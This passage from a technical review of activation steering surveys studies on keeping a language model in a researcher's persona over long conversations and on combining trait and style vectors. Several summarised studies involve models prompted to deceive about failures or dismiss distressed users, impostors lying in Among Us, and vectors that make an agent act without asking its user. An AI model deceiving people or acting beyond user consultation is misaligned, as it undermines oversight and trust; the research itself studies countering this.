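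Suppose b is 0, steering adds 2 to the log-odds, and each turn of ordinary helpfulness subtracts 0.2. If the evidence simply adds up, it cancels the effect of steering after ten turns, and the character's probability falls from 88% to 50%. Steering still adds 2 to the log-odds at that point, and without it the probability would be 12%. After 20 turns, the probability would be 12% with steering and 2% without, so steering would seem to have stopped working.

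In the equation, evidence grows more slowly than it would by simple addition, because the tenth example adds less than the first. If α is 0.5, N turns count as only √N turns, and the opposing evidence takes 100 turns to cancel the steering. If α is 0.3, it takes 27. Stronger steering also lasts disproportionately longer. With α at 0.5, doubling the steering strength extends the 100 turns to 400, whereas under simple addition it would extend 10 turns only to 20.

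Increasing the steering strength helps only up to a limit. Bigelow and colleagues found that beyond a certain strength, answers approached an even split between yes and no, however many examples the context contained. In Llama 3.1 8B, the range of usable strengths was about twice as wide for three "dark" personalities, such as narcissism, as for two nihilistic ones.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation by asking models whether they would say statements typical of a given personality. The context already held up to 128 such questions, answered in character. As the number of examples grew, the models switched fairly suddenly from their default answers to the character's. Steering towards the character made the switch happen after fewer examples, and steering away delayed it. Steering away is the case most like using steering to resist drift. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between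 predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 at steering strengths not used to fit the equation. Llama 3.1 70B switched after only a few examples, so context may have more influence in larger models.

The fit is very good, but the task was simple. Every example pointed the same way, and every answer was one word. The equation also describes averages over 100 random sequences, so it is a poor guide to when a particular run will switch. The drift that Ding and colleagues measured in coding sessions appeared within a few steps and then stopped growing. That corresponds to an α close to 1, where later evidence adds almost nothing and strong enough steering would outweigh it indefinitely.

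In a real run, the steered model writes much of its own context. If its replies count as evidence for the character, early steering could reduce the need for steering later. The agent Paul stayed in character for at least one reply after losing his description, which fits this idea. Bigelow and colleagues did not test it, because they supplied all the examples themselves.

Their account also treats the direction as fixed. But when they recomputed the steering vector with even one example in the context, its cosine similarity with the original vector dropped sharply. A direction taken from single questions may therefore suit the first reply better than replies much later in the conversation.

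### Twenty turns on one concept

Xenos and colleagues compared steering with prompting in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B. The model had to keep bringing a concept, such as islands or pharmaceutical regulation, into the conversation. Each conversation began with an ordinary instruction and continued with 19 fixed follow-ups that suited any subject but required the model to remember what it had said. Five concepts and six openings gave 30 conversations per method.

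An LLM judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both. The table compares the average over the first three turns with the average over the last three:

| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Difference-of-means steering | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
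| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The prompted model stayed fluent but mentioned the concept less often over the conversation. Difference-of-means steering kept the concept in about half the replies to the end, but most of those replies became unreadable. If the context had gradually outweighed the steering, the replies would have stayed readable while the concept faded. The belief account therefore describes the prompt's decline better than the steering's.

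Contrastive covariance steering, which filters confounds out of the steering vector, began with much better prose than difference-of-means steering, and its prose quality fell far less over the conversation. The quality of the steering direction therefore seems to matter more as a conversation goes on.

The comparison with prompting is less certain. The final averages come from about 90 replies per method in 30 conversations, so chance could explain a lead of nine percentage points. The system prompt was also a single sentence telling the model to focus on the concept, whereas a team emulating a researcher would write pages. A concept is also easier to maintain than a person's judgement, because a model can mention islands in any reply without changing its conclusions.

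### Repetition and the stored context

Difference-of-means steering lost fluency because the model kept repeating the same phrases. Xenos and colleagues observed this with a persistent *key-value cache*, which stores numbers that each layer computed for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. In layers after the steered one, these numbers include the effects of the steering. By the fifteenth turn, steering affects the current token both directly and through the numbers stored from the previous fourteen turns.

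Repeated text makes the problem worse, because a phrase that has already appeared several times becomes more likely to appear again. The test settings probably contributed too. Xenos and colleagues had the model always choose the most likely next token, with no penalty for repetition, which makes loops harder to escape than random sampling does.

The test does not separate the effect of the stored numbers from that of the repetitive text. An operator could separate the two by reprocessing the transcript without steering before each turn. If the loops stopped, the stored numbers would be the main cause, and occasional reprocessing might be enough to prevent them. If the loops continued, the operator would have to remove the repetitive passages.

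Steering can also be much less effective when it isn't applied to the context. Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token, including the prompt's, with steering only the reply's tokens. When they told Llama 3.3 70B to deflect questions about its mistakes, its honesty score without steering was 24 out of 100. Constant addition raised the score to 75 when applied to every token, but only to 38 when applied to the reply alone. Mirroring, which reflects out-of-character activations across a boundary, raised it to 62 and 42 respectively. They suggest that steering the prompt's tokens weakens the bad instructions before the model begins to answer.

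Steering was also tested in longer conversations between two copies of Llama. One copy played an assistant with a harmful system prompt and was steered against that prompt, while the other played an unsteered user. In the honesty test, the user asked about a different concealed part of a failure in each of five turns. The 20 scenarios included the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the blood-testing company Theranos. The assistant stayed honest and coherent under constant addition, mirroring, and target projection (which moves out-of-character activations to a fixed value).

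The compassion test consisted of 40 ten-turn conversations in which a distressed user sought support from an assistant prompted to be dismissive. All three rules kept the assistant compassionate, but it became less coherent under constant addition and stayed coherent under the other two. The share of four-word sequences that repeated within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with constant addition, rose less with target projection, and stayed steady with mirroring. A five-turn test might have made all three rules look safe.

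Constant addition also kept projections far above those of ordinary compassionate replies throughout, while projections under the conditional rules moved towards the ordinary range. This is probably why the conditional rules caused less repetition.

The result is encouraging for activation capping, which is mirroring at a strength of ½. However, Herbster and colleagues used a strength of 3 in the compassion test, which moves a token from one unit below the boundary to five units above it. Capping moves the token much less, so it should disturb the text less but leaves less margin if a later layer pulls the token back.

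Steering can also last through a more complicated interaction. In Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the other players, Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors towards honesty. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirroring. The effect evidently lasted long enough to change the outcome of many games, though win rates don't show whether it weakened during a game.

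### When the user pulls the other way

People working with an emulated researcher will often disagree with her, and their arguments become part of her context. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of pressure in *Model vs. User*, using ten-turn conversations about conflicts between two values, such as self-direction and security. They pushed the assistant towards one value with a system prompt or activation steering, while a simulated user argued for the same value or the opposite one. They tested Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

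After each turn, they processed the transcript again without steering and used a linear classifier to estimate the balance between the two values from the activations. Turning steering off for this step kept it from inflating the score. The classifier was only moderately accurate, and they did not check its estimates for the conversations against human judgements.

Some effects were strong in the first turn and then weakened. In the clearest case, a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. Qwen's score was 2.10 standard deviations towards self-direction in the first turn but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn onwards. The prompt doesn't account for all of this fall, because Qwen's score also started high with the same user and no system prompt. It then fell by 1.18 between the first and last turns, compared with 1.96 with the prompt. Testing only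 the first reply would therefore have mistaken some of Qwen's own initial preference for an effect of the prompt.

Activation steering generally faded less than system prompting when it and the user both pushed against the model's default preference. The larger Llama normally preferred universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) to power. With a system prompt favouring power, its score moved 0.94 back towards universalism during the conversation. With steering by constant addition, the score moved 0.44 further towards power, and the text stayed coherent (91.7 out of 100).

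When Liscio and colleagues steered the smaller Llama towards security, the value score also held, but the model fell into repetitive loops and its coherence score was 28.5, compared with 92.9 without steering. Both experiments would look successful if judged only by the value score.

The breakdown depended on the steering direction. All three models became less coherent when steered towards security but stayed fluent when steered towards self-direction. Both Llama models also broke down when steered towards universalism, which they already tended to favour, so opposing a model's preferences does not fully explain the loops. Reducing the steering strength when the activations already pointed in the intended direction delayed the loops but did not prevent them. Conditional steering therefore helps less reliably than the compassion test alone would suggest.

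When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favoured won in 39 of 48 combinations of model, method and condition. Bigelow and colleagues write this default preference as b in their equation. An emulated researcher would be hardest to keep stable where she disagrees with the Assistant, which may be where her judgement is most useful.

### Prompt reminders as a yardstick

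A team could also remind the model who it is supposed to be. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. The character, a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, wrote half of the turns. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. After every four turns, four LLM judges rated the latest messages on an 18-item scale of ADHD symptoms with a maximum score of 54.

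Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full character description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. In the best method, which slowed it by 87%, another model compared the student model's recent behaviour on each item with its behaviour at the start, then wrote two to four sentences about what to correct. The student model received these sentences for its next reply only.

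The 87% covers the period after the eighth turn, when the reminders could first take effect. Over the whole conversation, the median fall was still 6.9 points, about a third of the 21.0 points without reminders. The best method may also have had a scoring advantage, because the corrections addressed the same 18 items that the judges rated. A student could improve on those items without becoming more convincing in other ways.

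Reminders sent only when the character had slipped were no better overall than reminders on a fixed schedule, but conditional rules for steering often did better than constant steering. Steering when it isn't needed disturbs text that was already fine, whereas an extra reminder probably does little harm. The success of the specific corrections also suggests that a team should measure several aspects of a simulated researcher and respond to the ones that have changed, whether it uses prompts or steering.

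The 87% is not directly comparable with the steering results because the studies measured different things. Reminders are still a strong baseline, so a team should give the prompted version of its researcher specific corrections before concluding that steering is better.

### From 20 turns to a working day

The longest steered conversations in these studies had 20 turns, whereas the coding session that Ding and colleagues studied had 9,643 agent steps. A step is not the same as a turn, but the difference is still very large. Xenos and colleagues also limited each reply to 300 tokens, so their model wrote at most 6,000 tokens in a conversation, roughly the length of a long essay.

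For contrastive covariance steering, the share of replies that passed fell by 13 percentage points over about 17 turns, and the results do not show what would happen next. If the share kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero after about 120 turns. If the decline levelled off, four replies in five might still pass by the end of the day. If loops made further loops more likely, the run could fail much sooner.

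The belief equation does not answer the question either, because small differences in α lead to very different predictions over a long run. In the earlier example, steering added 2 to the log-odds and the first turn subtracted 0.2. After 9,643 turns, the context would have subtracted about 20 if α were 0.5, far more than steering added, but only 0.5 if α were 0.9. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their equation to at most 128 short examples, which is little basis for predicting a whole day's work.

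Research runs also contain things that these conversations lacked, such as code, error messages and compaction, which replaces earlier context with a shorter summary. After compaction, the model processes the shortened context from scratch, and the activations stored for the old context are discarded. This might end a loop, or the summary might preserve the repetition. Experimental results could also interrupt a loop by giving the model something new to write about.

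A team could test how long steering keeps working by letting several steered runs continue on real research until they fail. The team could track the researcher's decisions, the projections and the amount of repetition to see whether the character or the prose breaks down first. If the prose usually failed after about 300 steps, for example, the team could start a fresh context after 200.

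## Combining several trait directions

The long-conversation tests steered towards one concept or value at a time. A researcher is sceptical, blunt, curious and careful at once, so a team relying on trait directions would have to apply several together. Steering along one direction usually changes the other traits too.

### How corrections overlap

Suppose the directions for scepticism and bluntness have a cosine of 0.4. A correction of 3 along the scepticism direction then also raises the projection onto bluntness by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the researcher was already as blunt as she should be, a ceiling on bluntness would pull her back by 1.2, which lowers scepticism by 0.48. Repeating the two corrections would eventually settle both projections, but a team can also calculate the right amounts directly. For a push of *a* along scepticism and *b* along bluntness:

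change in scepticism = a + 0.4b

change in bluntness = 0.4a + b

If the scepticism and bluntness directions have unit length and a cosine of 0.4, raising scepticism by 3 without changing bluntness means adding 3.57 times the scepticism direction and subtracting 1.43 times the bluntness direction. This moves the activation 3.27 units. With a cosine of 0.9, the multipliers rise to 15.8 and 14.2, and the activation moves 6.9 units. Similar traits are harder to separate because larger moves are more likely to damage the text. Small overlaps can add up. If ten directions each have a cosine of 0.1 with an eleventh, pushing by 3 along each of the ten moves the projection on the eleventh by 3.

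Another remedy is to *orthogonalise* the directions by subtracting one direction's component along the other, so that their cosine becomes 0. But the subtracted part may belong to the trait. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that the vectors for agreeableness and openness depended on each other, and that results dropped significantly after orthogonalising them. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) instead trains each vector on activations shifted by the earlier vectors. Without this step, steering several traits at once succeeded much less often.

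### Adding up the Big Five

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, the *Big Five*: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Chen and colleagues' procedure to find a vector for each end of each trait, ten in all. Extraversion, for example, has one vector for "outgoing" and another for "solitary".

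Most of these vectors worked well individually. Adding twice the "outgoing" vector raised an LLM judge's rating for that trait from 45.4 to 97.7 out of 100. The "self-interested" vector raised the rating for its trait only from 7.7 to 20.8, perhaps because safety training works against that trait. The model already scored 93.5 for being dependable, which left little room for improvement.

Adding vectors also had the expected effects. The sum of "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness on a questionnaire that Feng and colleagues had turned into short scenarios. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. The ten vectors were only approximately orthogonal. For instance, "nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine similarity, probably because writers often describe anxious people as inattentive.

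Feng and colleagues then let the combination change during a conversation. Before each reply, their system goes through four steps:

1. The model reads the character's description and the user's message, and predicts an adjustment between −2 and 2 for each of the five traits.
2. The system drops every adjustment between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. It multiplies each remaining adjustment by the vector for that trait and adds up the results.
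4. It adds this sum to the residual stream at one layer while the model writes its reply.

If the model predicts 1.5 for neuroticism, −1 for conscientiousness and 0.3 for extraversion, the system adds 1.5 times the neuroticism vector, subtracts the conscientiousness vector and leaves out extraversion. In one scenario, an overwhelmed food truck owner is invited to join a trade association. The unsteered model wrote a composed reply about managing his time better. With conscientiousness turned down, the model had him complain about a failing generator and a health inspector before promising to think about the invitation.

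Feng and colleagues tested six models on 800 such scenarios in 100 dialogues. The judge preferred the steered reply to the unsteered one in 73.2% to 90.8% of comparisons, depending on the model. For depth and relevance of information, it preferred the steered reply in only 48.0% to 61.4%. The comparison with an unsteered model doesn't show whether steering was necessary, since a written instruction to sound more nervous might have worked as well.

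On PersonalityBench, an independent set of about 90 questions per trait, the trait vectors averaged 9.60 on Llama 3 8B, almost the same as fine-tuning at 9.61. A prompt describing the trait scored 9.43, a prompt with a single adjective scored 8.39, and an older form of activation steering scored 8.20. The benchmark tests one trait at a time, so the near tie with fine-tuning is evidence only for the individual vectors, not for their sums.

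Adjusting the traits at every turn would suit a simulated researcher who is blunt about a weak argument but patient with a new student. However, the model that chooses the adjustments is also the one that drifts, so if it has started to play her as an agreeable assistant, it may predict that no adjustment is needed. Limits calibrated on the real researcher's answers would not have this weakness.

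### Up to four vectors at once

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown had much less success adding vectors together in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026). They built persona vectors for 36 writing preferences from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing. One PLUME user, for example, wants emails about paper reviews to be sharply critical and assertive, with short sentences and asides in parentheses. The preferences in each set like this are meant to go together, so contradictory instructions are unlikely to explain any failure.

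Subbiah and colleagues first tuned each vector's layer and strength separately, looking for the strongest expression of the trait that kept coherence at 75 out of 100 or better. They then combined vectors in four ways:

- *Orthogonalised*: remove the second vector's component along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- *Different layers*: add each vector at its own layer.
- *Tuned mean*: average the vectors after multiplying each by its tuned strength.
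- *Unit norm*: scale every vector to length 1, average them and multiply the result by one shared strength.

With two vectors, every method weakened the traits. The table gives the average loss in trait score, out of 100, compared with steering for each trait alone:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B: loss | Qwen 2.5 7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: loss | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
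| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Geometry explains part of the trade-off. Two pushes of length 10 at right angles combine into one of about 14. If each was already close to the limit the model could tolerate, their sum exceeds it. Averaging them reduces the total push to about 7, which is safer, but each trait gets only 5. With four vectors, the average has a length of 5 and each trait gets 2.5. This fits the unit-norm results, where coherence rose and the traits faded as Subbiah and colleagues added vectors without raising the shared strength.

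When Subbiah and colleagues combined four vectors, most methods showed either no trait expression or negative expression, meaning the judge found the text contrary to the preferences. This failure comes partly from the change of task, because they tested on summaries and emails, where many single vectors had already lost some of their effect. Attributes that are less closely related can be easier to combine. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that attributes with nearly orthogonal vectors, such as language and conciseness, can be added without one overwriting the other.

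### Which pairs combine

How well two traits combine also depends on whether the model already has them. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3 8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including sarcasm, assertiveness and optimism. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. A pair was dominant if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fell by more than 20.

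Of the 171 pairs, 64 were constructive, 67 were dominant and 40 were destructive. All 40 destructive pairs combined two traits that the model did not strongly express by default. Only 35 of the 120 pairs of this kind were constructive. When the model strongly expressed only one of the traits by default, 26 of 48 pairs were constructive and the rest were dominant. All three pairs of traits that it already strongly expressed were constructive.

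A trait that appears without steering has an advantage in this test because its vector doesn't need to change the model's behavior much. Zeng and colleagues also applied both vectors at the highest strength they had tried, so gentler steering might have produced fewer collapses. Still, a simulated researcher needs little steering for traits the model already shows by default, such as conscientiousness. The traits that set her apart from the Assistant would be harder to combine.

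### Directions that read a trait but do not change it

Researchers disagree about how much the Big Five directions overlap. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found them nearly orthogonal in Llama 3.3 70B. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, report that Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim found the directions to be geometrically dependent on one another.

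The method used to find trait directions affects how much they overlap. Frising and Balcells had Llama fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and recorded its activations while it played them. For each trait, they fitted a linear regression to predict the characters' scores from the activations. Regression finds whatever best distinguishes high scores from low ones, so it can discard features that several traits share, which a difference of means would keep.

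The regression directions worked better for detecting traits than for steering. They cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait, although Frising and Balcells had not used those adjectives to find them. Steering along them could shift which statements the model chose from a list, such as "I am the life of the party" or "I don't talk a lot", but barely changed its open-ended answers. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect even on choices from the list.

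A direction can predict a trait well without being a good direction to steer along. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and sarcasm raises both by 1, but the second also varies widely with the topic. A regression that predicts sarcasm would put almost all its weight on the first number, because it is more reliable. Steering along the regression's direction would therefore barely change the second number, and would make only about half of the change that sarcasm normally makes.

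The steering may also have been weak simply because Frising and Balcells changed the activation only at the last token of the input. Herbster and colleagues overcame opposing prompts by steering every token. For an emulated researcher, the prompt and the steering would normally agree, so the prompt's stronger influence would matter mainly where it describes the researcher incorrectly or incompletely.

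### Orthogonal directions, one behaviour

Even orthogonal directions can affect the same behaviour. Suppose an agent's activation has two coordinates, and the agent acts without asking whenever they add up to more than 5. If the activation starts at (2, 2), adding either (2, 0) or (0, 2), which are orthogonal, makes the agent act without asking.

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built vectors for five traits of AI agents in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Yap tested them in 50 scenarios in which the model could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The largest cosine similarity between any two vectors was 0.086, so based on geometry alone, a push of 3 along one should have moved another by at most 0.26.

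The effects on behaviour overlapped much more. The table gives them in standard deviations, at the same steering strength for each vector:

| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy | Effect on tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool-use eagerness | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

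Every vector made the model less likely to ask the user, including the deference vector, which was supposed to make it ask more. Yap concludes that the five traits share one underlying "agency" behaviour, a choice between acting and asking. The vectors still differed in how they made the model act. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, while with the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% were web searches.

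The autonomy column overstates the evidence for a single shared behaviour. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user, so a run in which it did nothing also counted. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on autonomy but increased tool use only slightly, and he describes their main effect as suppressing behaviour. The autonomy and deference scores also come from the same count, so one rises as the other falls. The better evidence is that the autonomy and deference vectors both increased the use of other tools, which he counted separately.

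The cosines also need careful interpretation because most of the vectors came from different layers, where activations are not directly comparable. Only the tool-use and risk vectors came from the same layer, and their cosine was −0.065. The risk vector is another example of a direction that predicts a trait without changing it. The classifiers behind these two vectors predicted their traits about equally well, but steering with the risk vector never led the model to act more on its own.

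These problems don't change the practical lesson that a low cosine similarity between two trait directions doesn't guarantee separate effects. For example, a team that steers its simulated researcher to be more persistent could also make it stop asking for advice.

### Starting from the combination

Instead of adding trait directions together, a team can find a single direction for the whole combination. Zai and colleagues tried this with eight "cognitive functions" from Jung's theory of personality, including one for exploring possibilities and another for checking their logic. The theory is controversial among psychologists, but Zai and colleagues use it only as a set of labels.

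They collected self-descriptions of more than 2,100 fictional characters and had models answer a questionnaire as each character. To find the direction for a single function, they took the difference of means between the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, using their answers to five open questions. For a joint direction, they ranked the characters by the sum of two scores and repeated the procedure.

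Zai and colleagues then found the weighted sum of the two single directions that was closest to the joint direction, and measured the length of the remainder. The joint direction has length 1, so a perfect match leaves 0 and a random direction leaves about 1. Across twelve combinations, the remainder averaged 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. For unrelated pairs of functions, it was 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38, respectively.

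A remainder of 0.38 corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, so adding the right single directions usually gives a direction close to the joint one. The worst combination in Llama left a remainder of 0.65, or about 41 degrees. Some of the remainder may be noise, since each direction comes from only 20 characters. Zai and colleagues showed that one joint direction changed both of its intended scores in Llama, but they did not test whether it steered better than the sum of the single directions.

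For an emulated researcher, the same approach would mean contrasting her answers with her colleagues'. The resulting joint direction could capture habits that exist only in combination, such as being blunt specifically when she doubts a result. But a team cannot adjust one trait within the joint direction without finding a separate direction for it.

*BILLY* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the persona vectors of characters such as a creative professional and an environmentalist, and steered one model with the result. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the steered Qwen 2.5 7B scored 4.71 for originality, compared with 4.07 when a prompt told it to take several perspectives and 4.24 when several models discussed the question. Scores for detail were almost the same. This is a much easier test than keeping four specified traits visible, because originality can rise even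 if one persona contributes most of the ideas.

Adding several trait vectors is therefore most promising when the traits are few, need only small corrections, and affect different parts of the text. All of these studies added vectors to the activations, and none tested several caps together. Caps might cause fewer problems because they would seldom all act at once.

Before combining directions, a team could steer along each one separately and measure every trait in the researcher's answers. For example, steering for scepticism by one unit might make her decisions 0.4 units blunter. The team could then use these measured effects in place of cosines in the equations for overlapping corrections. The equations would hold only while the effects stay roughly proportional to the steering strength, so the team would still have to test the final combination.

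## Whether a few directions can represent one researcher

Even if a team could combine trait directions without interference, the result might not be a particular person. Suppose a researcher reviews a paper about detecting lies in a language model's answers. In her usual style, she writes three short paragraphs with no pleasantries. She starts by assuming the result is wrong, as her disposition leads her to do with most papers. Then she notices that the lies in the dataset are all longer than the true answers, and asks for a new test with matched lengths. She needs knowledge of how such detectors fail to spot this problem, and judgement to see that it matters more here than the small sample.

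A model could reproduce her style and scepticism but miss the problem with length. Its review would sound like hers, so colleagues who rely on her to catch such problems would have no reason to check for them again.

### Labelling a person and reproducing one

A few traits can distinguish many people. If each trait has five levels, from very low to very high, five traits make 5⁵ = 3,125 profiles. Ten traits make about 9.8 million, and fifteen make about 30 billion, more than the number of people alive. The useful number is smaller because traits correlate and most people are near the middle. If everyone fell within the middle three levels, five traits would make only 243 profiles. Still, ten or fifteen traits could probably give every researcher in a field a unique profile.

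But a label only has to differ from other people's labels. A staff number identifies a researcher without helping anyone predict which experiment she would run next. A trait profile is more informative, since a very sceptical person will presumably reject more papers. But it still contains little information, less than the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions, because there are only 3,125 possible profiles.

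Steering alone can reproduce only a limited number of answer patterns. Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer, and a team changes only the steering strengths for five traits, each with five settings. On a fixed list of questions, the model can produce at most 3,125 different sets of answers. Twelve yes-or-no questions have 4,096 possible sets, and 24 have about 16.8 million, while ten traits with five settings each could produce at most about 9.8 million. Finer settings would help only if they changed an answer.

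However, real researchers would produce only a small fraction of the possible sets. Someone who distrusts one small study will probably distrust the next, and if a few dispositions explained most disagreements between researchers, 3,125 sets might be enough. The limit also applies only to a fixed prompt, and adding the researcher's papers would change the answers. The counting argument therefore shows that trait levels do not contain a person's reasoning, but they might still bring out similar reasoning in a model that already has the relevant knowledge.

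### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours, including personality traits and public figures such as Alan Turing and Marie Curie. They used the persona-vector procedure to build one vector per behaviour at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, from 200 combinations of prompts and questions, and added it at strengths from 1 to 20. For the comparison, they simply told the unsteered model who or what to be. GPT-4.1 rated how well each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

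| Type of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar types of person | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Alan Turing, Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting on traits, but scored 37.7 points lower on public figures. It scored 40 to 60 points below prompting on some targets, including the profession of doctor, which also requires specific knowledge. For formatting, steering could produce double spacing, but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

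Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions but cannot inject knowledge. But the knowledge was apparently already in the model and the steering vector failed to bring it out, since a prompt with Curie's name was enough to produce an imitation that the judge found convincing. One possible reason is that a name in the prompt passes through every layer, so the model can retrieve facts about Curie early on and refer back to them later. A vector added at layer 15 has no effect on the earlier layers. Steering at other layers might work better, but Bas and Novak tried only one.

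As the steering strength increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Trait scores probably dropped at high strengths because the text had become too incoherent to resemble anyone. Simulations of public figures scored worst overall and began to deteriorate at relatively low strengths.

Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. If these averages include the strongest steering settings, they make well-tuned steering look worse than it is.

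The good result for traits also needs some caution, because the judge rated how strongly a trait showed, which favours exaggeration. A text could score 90 for extraversion without reading like something an actual extravert would write. Bas and Novak acknowledge that the judge may have rewarded caricature.

They also found that the separation between the positive and negative examples barely predicted how well steering would work, with a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours. Braun's more successful predictor divided the distance between the groups by the spread within them. Vectors built from more examples could be used for stronger steering. A team collecting a researcher's answers should therefore probably look for more answers rather than the most extreme ones.

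The study compared steering with prompting but did not test them together, which is its main limitation for emulating a researcher. A team would name her in the prompt, include her papers and use steering as well. The poor result for Turing and Curie is evidence against replacing the prompt with a vector, but it is little evidence about whether adding a vector to a good prompt would help.

### Directions from a person's own writing

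A team could build a direction from the person's writing instead of from named traits. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* for users whose tweets, reviews, headlines or academic writing appear in two public benchmarks. They had GPT-3.5 write a neutral version of each text from the same request, then ran both versions through Llama 2 7B. For each user, they averaged the differences in activation at the last token to get a *style vector*.

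They tested the vector by adding it while the model wrote new text, then measuring how much the wording overlapped with what the user had actually written. Overlap rose by about 8% on average compared with the unsteered model.

Titles of academic papers improved by 25.8% on one measure of overlap and 10.2% on another, while abstracts improved by only 0.2% and 0.8%. A title can show a personal habit, such as a colon followed by a subtitle, in a few words. An abstract has to follow the conventions of a field and report particular results, so there may be less room for style, and most of what makes it a researcher's own is content.

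In one example, a user often wrote headlines of the form "Tips for …" or "What Parents Need to Know". The tokens in those headlines that best matched the style vector were a colon and pieces of these phrases. The steered model used a colon and the word "Tips" in a headline about online safety for teenagers. The vector had captured a recognisable habit, but one that would not help predict the user's opinions.

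Some of the vector may not be specific to the user. GPT-3.5 wrote all the neutral versions, so the subtraction also captures whatever distinguishes people in general from GPT-3.5. Jeong and colleagues' direction for simulated users had a similar problem, since it represented what users have in common. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with steering by another user's vector. That comparison would have shown how much of the improvement depended on using the right person's vector.

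Personal texts also contain a lot that says little about their author. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, try to remove it by measuring, for each token in a text, how much more likely the token becomes when the model has read the user's other texts:

effect of the user = log p(token, given her other texts) − log p(token, without them)

Suppose a researcher's review contains the word "confound". If the model gives that word a probability of 2% without her other reviews and 8% with them, the effect is log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability of "the" rises from 30% to 31%, the effect is 0.03. The method keeps the tokens with large effects, has a model turn them into a fluent description of the user's preferences, and computes the steering vector from this description instead of the raw history.

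But her other reviews also show what she works on, which makes her subject's vocabulary more likely. Here too, a colleague's reviews on the same subject would be a better baseline.

People also write differently in different situations, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, give each user one general vector and several specific ones, each for a group of similar requests. In a headline task with Llama 3 8B, word overlap was 0.155 without personalisation, 0.177 with the general vector alone and 0.187 with both. A researcher who is harsh in reviews and patient with students might likewise need more than one vector to represent her manner alone.

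### A shared backbone and conflicting details

Even within one piece of writing, different aspects of style can correspond to different activation directions. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026), a language model rewrote a sample of an author's writing to change one aspect at a time, such as the tone or the structure, while keeping the meaning. Subtracting the activations for the rewrites from those for the original gave one direction per aspect.

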